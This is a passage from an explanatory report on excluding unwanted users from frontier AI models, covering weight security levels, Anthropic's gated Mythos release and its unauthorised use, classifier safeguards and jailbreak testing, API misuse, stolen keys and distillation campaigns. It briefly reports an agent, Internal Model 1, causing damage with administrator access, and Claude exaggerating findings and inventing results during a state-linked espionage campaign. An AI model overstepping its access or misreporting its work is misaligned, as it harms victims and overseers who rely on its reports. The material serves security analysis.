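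*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), identifies 38 ways to steal weights and sets out five security levels, each defined by the most capable attacker that a developer's defences could probably withstand.

| Security level | Attackers the defences should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders |
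| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking services |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

These levels are close to a ready-made scale of excludability, because they grade exclusion by the skill and resources needed to defeat it. A laboratory at level 3 may keep out a criminal gang but not a foreign intelligence service. But the levels only rank defences, and only against theft. A developer could protect its weights very well and still let customers misuse the model through a public service with weak safeguards.

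The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes the highest level as protection that could plausibly stop institutions whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known. Researchers' working habits make even the lower levels harder to reach. According to *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and closed models' weights, researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own machines and laptops, though the speaker expected developers to increasingly confine weights to data centres.

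AI labs have said little about which security level they meet. Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) reviewed their public statements in August 2025. Google DeepMind said it had implemented level 2. OpenAI said it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks but did not name a level or say which attackers it could withstand. Stein-Perlman guessed that OpenAI was slightly above level 2.

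Anthropic says it has met its own security standard, which is meant to protect against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies and state hackers who attack widely rather than single out one company. But the standard excludes insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Stein-Perlman considers this a serious gap, because the exclusion probably applies to many employees and an outside hacker may be able to take over an employee's account.

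*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, is somewhat more favourable and puts the leading companies at roughly level 3, which would still leave them exposed to attacks by states. It also cites security lapses, including a hacker's reported entry into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and unauthorised use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The July incident is another reason to doubt their security, because an agent with administrator access to its developer's computers is in much the same position as a dishonest insider.

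A laboratory that guarded its weights perfectly could still lose its discoveries about how to build better models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the five levels to these discoveries and finds 44 ways to steal them. Unlike weights, which are stored in files that a company can lock up, the discoveries are content in Hess and Ostrom's sense. They are in employees' heads as well as in code and documents, and some can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A competitor that learns them can use them to build a similar model without access to the original.

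### Whether to keep the strongest models internal

By November 2026, whether to release a model at all had become a practical question. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debate, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. One proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and offer outsiders products built with them, for example in science and mathematics.

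Anthropic's spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company. OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic sells access to its models, so it has a commercial reason to resist the idea that withholding them is the answer. But the Hugging Face break-in strongly supports its point, since Internal Model 1 did its damage without being released.

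The case for withholding a model is stronger where the main worry is misuse by outsiders. Fraudsters and spies cannot use a model they cannot reach, and the developer gains time to improve its safeguards. How much time is uncertain, but OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon.

In July 2026 OpenAI kept everyone outside the company from using or copying Internal Model 1. To get the model, an outsider would have had to break into OpenAI's network or recruit an employee. Nobody has published what that would cost, but if the estimates of level 2 or 3 are right, it was beyond most amateurs and within reach of a determined state. For an employee who already had access, almost the only obstacle was the risk of getting caught.

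## Release to approved organisations: Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it let several dozen organisations use the model to find and fix security flaws in their software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. This was a gated release of a hosted model, so the approved organisations used Mythos Preview through Anthropic's API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and never received the weights.

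### Why Anthropic restricted the model

Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

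These are a company's statements about its own product. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to get attention for it. A software developer without access to the model, he still thought the caution was justified. People who maintain widely used free software, including the Linux kernel, had recently begun to say that AI-written bug reports were no longer rubbish. He also quoted Anthropic's comparison with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which had turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

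Filters work poorly for this skill because defenders and attackers often make the same requests. Anthropic said it did not yet have safeguards that were strong and precise enough, so it limited access to approved organisations instead.

Anthropic expected the restricted release to work only for a while. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Anthropic wanted the most important defenders to check their software before then. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 later came close to matching Mythos Preview.

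### The organisations that got access

Anthropic's launch announcement names 12 organisations in the first group, including Anthropic itself, and mentions over 40 more. Excluding Anthropic, the total is slightly more than 50, which is consistent with the roughly 50 initial partners mentioned in later posts. The other 11 named organisations are the chipmakers Broadcom and Nvidia, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, and five more large technology companies: Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Cisco, Google and Microsoft.

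Partners could use the model for defensive work, such as scanning their own programs and open-source software for flaws, or staging attacks to test their own systems. Partners agreed to share what they learned with each other as far as they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days. Anthropic covered most of the early costs with up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source security.

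On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among those with access. Anthropic picked organisations where a successful attack on their software would do the most damage. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model.

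### What the partners found and fixed

The partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6.

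Outsiders can't check most of these findings, because companies keep flaws secret until they have fixed them. The figures for open-source software are easier to judge. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, examined 1,752 of these. They found that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 deserved the high or critical rating. Most of the flaws they examined were therefore real, but many were less serious than the model's rating. Anthropic estimated that, at the same rate, the full list would contain nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

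Finding a flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the fix. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had fixed 75. Anthropic noted that it was still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before publishing it, and that it had probably missed some fixes. It also acknowledged that the model was adding to the load on already overworked maintainers, some of whom had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 fixes, a count that seems to include less serious flaws. According to CyberScoop, the alliance and two other security bodies concluded in a joint report that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI.

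The restriction could reduce harm in two ways. While it lasted, it raised *E*, the cost of getting hold of this particular model. It also gave partners time to fix flaws, and each fix made attacks less rewarding, whichever model an attacker used. This second benefit can outlast the restriction, because a repaired web browser stays repaired after rival models catch up. But it depends on how many flaws people have fixed by then, and early figures for open-source software show that they had fixed only a small share.

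### Unauthorised use from the first day

A small group of outsiders began using Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg revealed this on 21 April, and The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* summarises its report. The group collected information about unreleased AI models in a private channel on the chat service Discord. They reached Mythos Preview through an Anthropic contractor's computer environment, and a person employed at a contractor appears to have helped. They had been able to use the model for about two weeks by the time of the report, and they showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

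The Discord group is not known to have attacked anybody. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* repeats Bloomberg's account that the members were building simple websites, and the group said it was motivated by curiosity. This is weak evidence that they were harmless, since it comes largely from the people who broke the rules. One member also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

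Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence that the access reached beyond that environment or affected its own core systems. The wording suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic learned of the intrusion from the journalists.

Vetting the partners did not prevent the April episode, because the weak point was a supplier's systems. Each organisation that can reach a model has its own employees, contractors and passwords, and the provider relies on all of them. The security requirements for the June group address part of this problem, whether or not the April episode prompted them.

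### The leak of Meta's LLaMA

Meta had less success with a different kind of gated release in 2023. That February it offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied and agreed to use them only for non-commercial research. Within about a week somebody had posted the files online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller versions on their laptops.

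Both models were meant for approved users but reached people without approval almost at once. In Schlager and Ostrom's terms, the Discord group were squatters. They could use Mythos Preview only while it ran on computers that somebody else controlled, and Anthropic or its contractor could cut them off. They could not alter the model or hand out copies, whereas anyone who downloaded LLaMA could do both, and Meta could not stop them.

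Revoking access does not take back what the model has already produced. If the group had asked Mythos Preview for a list of flaws in a bank's software, they would still have had the list after losing access. The list would have become less useful as the bank fixed the flaws, whereas someone with a copy of the weights could keep using it to find new ones. The provider also has to notice intruders before it can shut them out, which in this case apparently took two weeks.

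### One model under two names

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a model of this class to the public as Claude Fable 5. Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. A week before the release, Anthropic had said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough to make such a model public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient less than three months before the release.

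Fable 5's main safeguard was a set of AI-based filters called classifiers. When they detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. The same happened with suspected distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers to copy its abilities. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously, so they also caught harmless requests, but it reported that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

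In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks with these classifiers on, though nobody in that test was trying to get round them. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would unlock a wide range of harmful uses, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic did not expect to rule such methods out, but hoped to make them slow and expensive enough that it would catch people before they could use them widely, which amounts to deliberately raising *E*.

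The arrangement has continued with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out on 9 November. Anthropic confirmed in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that they are one underlying model. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anyone can buy Fable 5.2, but less capable models answer many of the questions users ask it about biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page. Customers must apply for Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme for either security work or the life sciences.

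The security programme has had three tiers since October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for applicants, sets out the terms.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Investigating attacks, studying malicious software, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
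| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

An individual applying for the lowest tier needs a paid account, a government-issued photo ID and a description of their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. For the middle tier, organisations must supply evidence of their expertise and confirm that they carry out background checks and replace their API keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier with the US government, and existing Glasswing members move into that tier. Anthropic forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and several other uses at every tier. Customers generally have to let Anthropic keep records of their use so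 that it can look for abuse, and Anthropic can withdraw their access at any time.

By November, access was much broader than it had been for Mythos Preview in April. An independent researcher with a passport could hope to be approved within days, though with more of the safeguards still in place than for a professional team that stages attacks.

### Two positions on the scale

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have the same weights and price but different degrees of excludability. Fable 5.2 is available through a public API, while Mythos 5.2 is a gated release. Customers of both are authorized users, but Mythos customers may obtain kinds of answers that Fable customers can't.

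Excludability therefore depends on who wants to use the model and for what, not on the weights alone. Almost anybody can have the model translate a letter, so *E* for that use is at most the price of an account. For help with attacking a company's network, *E* is low for a professional approved to do it and much higher for a stranger.

A criminal who wants this kind of help can reach the same weights in two ways. They can buy access to Fable and get round the classifiers, or they can get into Mythos, perhaps by deceiving the people who vet applicants or by taking over an approved customer's account. As with rival models, how hard it is to exclude the criminal depends on the easier route.

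As an invented example, if defeating Fable's classifiers for a given attack costs $200,000 and obtaining an approved account costs $30,000, then *E* is the lower of the two, $30,000. Doubling the strength of the classifiers would not change *E*. To make the attack more expensive, Anthropic would have to improve its vetting or its monitoring of approved accounts. Strict vetting also achieves little if the public version is easy to trick. Approving more organisations so that more honest defenders have access gives impostors more places to try.

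### The Commerce Department's order

On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model. The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, in the United States and abroad.

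The Commerce Department imposed these export controls and lifted them on 30 June, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable came back on 1 July, 19 days after the order. A few days earlier, the government had let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies return to Mythos 5, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

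The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* objected that the method was narrow and that such a finding did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws when tested on the same examples. This is an argument about marginal risk. If a person could get the same help elsewhere, the gap in Fable's safeguards added little risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases but also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming.

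A provider can exclude a group only if it can identify the group's members. Anthropic could identify Glasswing partners, but it couldn't tell American customers from French ones, so the narrow order became a ban on everybody. The order was effective only because the model was hosted. If the weights had been released, an order three days later couldn't have stopped people from using the copies they had already made.

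### OpenAI's trusted-access programme

OpenAI has also released models to vetted defenders. It announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a restricted model for security work, about a week after Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that OpenAI later gave approved researchers and organisations a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards so they could look for flaws and study malicious software.

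OpenAI reached this arrangement by loosening the safeguards for trusted people on a model it already sold to the public, while Anthropic started with a model for trusted organisations and built a public version once it had stronger safeguards. Both companies chose to gate these models, but the US government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

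### Which defenders get in first

Gating gives AI companies a lot of influence over who can defend themselves. Axios called them "kingmakers" in the cybersecurity business, because a security firm with the best model may find flaws and build products that its competitors can't match. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Most of the named launch partners were among the world's largest technology companies. CISA, the agency responsible for protecting critical American computer systems, was not in the programme in April, even though the National Security Agency was reportedly using the model. AI companies also earn money from the customers they select, so their choices may not depend on security alone.

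Small defenders had to wait for access to Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview at the time. Fable 5 did not meet this need because its classifiers blocked a lot of legitimate security work as well as dangerous work.

Anthropic's best reply is that much of the benefit reaches people who never use the model. A small clinic runs the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else, so it is safer once Microsoft or Mozilla has fixed a flaw. A patch for widely used software is close to a public good in the Ostroms' sense, since one clinic's use of it doesn't leave less for others and the maker has little reason to withhold it. The launch partners were large because their software is used almost everywhere, so their fixes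 protect the most people.

Anthropic also helped smaller defenders. Claude Security, a product that used its public models to find and repair flaws, helped customers fix more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes wider access to Mythos 5 through security companies' products from August, and a fund of $35 million in usage credits for open-source developers. Individuals could apply for access to Mythos models after the October changes.

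The reply is convincing for shared software but much less so for programs that a small organisation has written or commissioned for itself. No Glasswing partner was going to examine a regional water company's home-made billing system. If an attacker obtained a comparable model before that company did, the head start would have helped others but not the company. A fairer gated release would include such defenders sooner, but each would add accounts and suppliers for the provider to monitor.

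Between April and November 2026, Anthropic tried to stop anyone it had not approved from using Mythos models for hacking. The exclusion covered criminals, hostile states and, at first, most of the world's legitimate defenders. A few enthusiasts with a link to a contractor got round it in less than a day, apparently for little money. A stranger would have had to deceive the vetting process or take over an approved account, and nobody has published what that would cost. From June, a stranger could also buy Fable and try to defeat its classifiers, but outside testers had found no general way to do so in more than 1,000 hours of testing before its launch.

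## Public access through an API: espionage, resold accounts and copying at Anthropic

Most people who use a frontier model don't go through the vetting that Anthropic requires for Mythos. They give an email address and often a payment card, and can start at once. The provider lets strangers in by default and then tries to find and remove the ones it doesn't want, which makes the public API the main semi-excludable way of releasing a model. Anthropic has published detailed reports on unwanted users who gained access. Some lied about what they were doing, some used other people's accounts, and some wanted Claude's answers to train a rival model.

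### The checks on a public API

The first check on unwanted users comes at sign-up, when an email address, phone number or payment card links the account to somebody. A banned user needs a new email address, number or card to come back. The provider may also refuse whole countries. Anthropic doesn't support access from China, Russia or Iran, and OpenAI doesn't allow it from Russia. But users can get around these blocks with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country and is cheap and easy to get. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used to Run Influence Operation* (2026) reports that the Russian accounts OpenAI banned in August 2026 had used VPNs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports the same of a second Russian group that OpenAI banned in October.

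Anthropic applies a stricter check only to accounts it suspects and leaves the rest of the service open. Its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), explains that the company can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of someone reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, and that it bans accounts that don't provide this proof.

Rate limits cap how many requests an account holder can make, while refusal training and filters stop some requests from being fulfilled. In late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that its experts needed much longer than before to defeat the safeguards of some new models, although they had eventually succeeded with every system they tested.

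Monitoring can catch patterns that don't show up in any single request. Translating a love letter is harmless, but forty accounts that send the same letter under different names probably belong to a fraud ring. The provider can ban them all at once, but the fraudsters will already have made some use of the model.

### What a rate limit keeps out

A rate limit restricts volume. Suppose that a provider allows each account *r* requests a day, and that somebody wants *V* answers within *T* days. The number of accounts they need is at least

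*n* = *V* / (*rT*).

In an invented example, a provider limits each account to 1,000 requests a day, and an account costs $20 to set up. A company that wants ten million answers in 50 days needs 200 accounts, which cost $4,000, while a person who wants one dangerous answer needs only one account. Halving the limit raises the company's cost to $8,000 but leaves the person's cost at $20.

Rate limits therefore raise *E*, the exclusion cost, for harmful uses that require many requests, such as copying a model or attacking hundreds of organisations at once. They do almost nothing against someone who needs a single harmful answer, so the only obstacles that person faces are refusals and filters.

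Providers would need rate limits even if all their customers were honest, because their chips are limited. API access is therefore partly subtractable, although the weights are not. At busy times, API access resembles one of Buchanan's clubs, and rate limits stop a few heavy users from crowding out the rest.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that ran largely on Claude Code, its tool for programming with Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

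Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as going from scouting to attack and deciding which stolen data to keep. In one example, Claude worked on a victim's database for two to six hours, while the human operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, including passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check all its results.

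The group claimed to be doing defensive testing for legitimate security firms, and it gave Claude small tasks that each looked harmless. People who open a public account can make such a claim without proving it. Organisations that apply for the stronger Mythos tiers have to supply evidence of their expertise, so the group would have found it harder to use the same story there.

Anthropic eventually detected the group because of the sustained scale of its attack, which peaked at several operations a second. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. The report doesn't give a start date for the campaign, so the time to detection is unknown, but the group had long enough to break into several organisations. A smaller or slower campaign might have gone undetected for longer.

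Outsiders have little to check this account against. The report names no victims and lists none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses, that investigators usually share so that others can look for the same attackers. Some security researchers complained about these omissions when the report came out. The 80 to 90% figure measures Claude's share of the tactical work, so it is weak evidence of how much the campaign depended on human decisions. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the account, since it sells AI and the report recommends that defenders use more of it. The passages about Claude making things up are more persuasive because they are bad publicity for the company.

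The September 2026 report gives investigators more information. It lists addresses and domain names for several groups, and Microsoft had described part of one operation in its own July report. Even so, The National (2026) quoted a user on X who objected that Anthropic was again publishing things that "cannot be verified".

### What the 2026 threat reports count

Anthropic's report covers seven kinds of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, from hacking and fraud to biological misuse and surveillance. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they don't show how common misuse is. The report gives the number of organisations targeted, records stolen or fake accounts banned in individual cases, but no overall total.

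One Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole email from at least eight. A Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, targeted about 50 organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates. In November 2025 Anthropic linked largely automated hacking to a state-sponsored group. Ten months later it had found the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, including people acting alone.

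All of the hacking cases Anthropic found involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none involved Fable or Mythos. Fable's stronger safeguards may have led attackers to use other models. But Fable 5 came out only on 9 June and was then offline for 19 days, so attackers had little time to try it before the period ended. Anthropic also can't report misuse that it failed to notice.

OpenAI's recent reports are shorter and cover one or two operations at a time. In early August, OpenAI banned accounts that a Cambodian scam operation had used for romance fraud and fake investments, and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Later that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a campaign to promote a supposed expert institute in Israel. The campaign seemed to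 have reached relatively few people. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation and an Iranian one that had placed almost 100 articles under false names.

The Russian operators in the October report mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, as Bot Mutiny notes. A filter can hardly block such requests, because ordinary office workers make them too. OpenAI could recognise the misuse only from who the users were and what else they did, so it banned the accounts. OpenAI's earlier report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), also pointed out that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages of their work. When they do, each company sees only part of the operation.

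Google's reports cover Gemini and other companies' AI tools. The September edition, summarised in SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026), describes groups linked to China, Iran and North Korea that used AI for tasks such as researching targets, translating lures and stealing cryptocurrency. Google disables their accounts and projects when it identifies them. SiliconANGLE reported that Google had not yet seen fully autonomous attack systems used against real targets. One espionage group had tried to design such a system with Gemini but had not got it working. By mid-November, Google was warning in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) that attackers were shifting to autonomous attacks.

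According to Techzine, Google's September report describes a Chinese-linked group that ran open-weight models on computers it had broken into to avoid the monitoring on commercial APIs. The case bears on exclusion because this group, at least, found monitoring enough of a nuisance to go to some trouble to avoid it.

### Stolen keys and resold accounts

Other attackers use someone else's account. An API key is a string of characters that identifies a customer's software to the provider, and anyone who has the key can use the model at that customer's expense. Companies often accidentally leave keys in published code or apps, where criminals search for them.

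Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private, took keys to AI services from several companies they had broken into. Anthropic reports that they used one of these keys for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking activist used only stolen keys for a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks, and obtained about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. All the keys came from customers' systems, and nobody broke into Anthropic's.

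Stolen keys are valuable, according to Anthropic, because thieves can sell them, run attacks on them for free, and expect any investigation to lead first to the rightful owner. Disabling a stolen key is also a harder decision for the provider than disabling a fraudulent account, because it cuts off a paying customer too. The seven-day limit on keys in the Mythos Red Team tier would have ended both of these thefts much sooner, unless the thieves could also get the replacement keys.

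The theft also shows how subtractable API access can be. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who was billed $25,000 for AI use he never authorised, and an organisation where unauthorised use reached nearly $1 million before anybody stopped it. Kirk works for Okta, which sells protection against stolen logins. His team examined stolen data that appeared on Telegram in August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and contained thousands of valid logins for technology and AI services and dozens of working API keys.

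Some resellers of access to frontier models steal accounts, and others open large numbers of fake ones to collect free trial credits. Kirk found that they advertise access at 70 to 90% below the official price, and earlier in the year Techzine reported discounts of 40 to 60% at one marketplace. One reseller that advertised Claude had nearly 900 active users. Many customers may just want cheap access or live in a country where the provider doesn't operate, and some don't realise they are breaking the provider's rules.

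With these discounts, someone Anthropic excludes may pay less for Claude than a customer it welcomes. But besides money, *E* includes the risk of being cheated by a reseller, which Anthropic did nothing to impose. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude, but sent its customers' questions to a different model and stole their real Anthropic logins.

The price of a stolen account is still one of the few published measures of how much it costs to get around exclusion. It more than doubled during 2026, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. This could mean that accounts have become harder to steal or that more people want them, and figures from Kasada, a security company, suggest the latter. On the criminal markets it monitors, average daily sales of paid AI accounts rose from six to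 3,845 in early 2026, while supply stayed about the same.

Getting access to an unreleased model is much harder. A Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel booking systems stole production keys from an AI vendor, and later targeted about thirty AI companies in about four days. He said he wanted to reach an unreleased Claude model. He tried more than a dozen ways, and Anthropic says they all failed. The Discord group that used Mythos Preview had a contact at a contractor, an advantage he lacked.

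### Copying Claude through its answers

The third group wanted Claude's answers for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic's terms forbid others to do it with Claude without permission.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges, each consisting of a request and its answer. According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them, Moonshot more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek more than 150,000.

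Copying continued after the February bans. In September, Anthropic reported that it had since disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese companies, and it gave totals for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
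| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February figure. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and the totals also include exchanges that served other purposes. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude, presented its answers as their own models' work, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

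The companies avoided the rate limits by spreading their requests over many accounts. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six requests per account per day. A limit low enough to stop this would have made Claude useless to ordinary customers. Alibaba used each account more heavily, making nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

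Anthropic now tries to trace groups of accounts to the organisation behind them, because banning accounts one by one achieves little. It also gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which is more useful for training another model. Some of the companies found ways to extract the full reasoning anyway. According to a September report in SecurityWeek, Google says it also has defences that make Gemini's answers less useful for training another model without permission.

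Anthropic is accusing its own competitors, and the attributions rest largely on account data that only it can see. But other American companies and the US government have made similar accusations. In April 2026 the White House official Michael Kratsios warned of "industrial-scale" copying by Chinese firms, and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) adds that OpenAI had complained earlier in the year. In September, according to MeriTalk, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly named six companies. Five of them also appear in Anthropic's September report. The agencies estimate that billions of tokens have been taken from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024. Techzine reports that some individual campaigns against Google's models have exceeded 100 million prompts.

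People disagree about how wrong this is. Lichtenberg (2026) places the February accusations in a long dispute over when normal industry practice becomes fraud. The fake accounts and stolen payment cards that Anthropic describes are plainly fraud, but it is less clear whether training on answers that somebody has paid for should be unlawful. It is also unclear what anyone can do about developers abroad. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubts that the US government's plans would frighten them.

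### When the ability leaves the service

In Hess and Ostrom's terms, a company that offers a public API sells content in the form of answers but keeps the artifact. A customer who collects enough answers can use them to train another model to do some of the same things. That model will keep working even if Anthropic then closes every account involved.

A company may not need an account to copy Claude. SenseTime, another of the seven companies, bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had obtained them from services that passed users' questions on to Claude. Anthropic can restrict who asks Claude questions much more easily than it can control who obtains the answers.

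Claude's safeguards don't pass to the new model, whose developer decides what it will refuse and who may use it. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that copying a frontier model can help another model acquire dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, even when the copied exchanges contain little on either subject. Copying could pass on general reasoning skill, which is useful for both harmful and harmless work.

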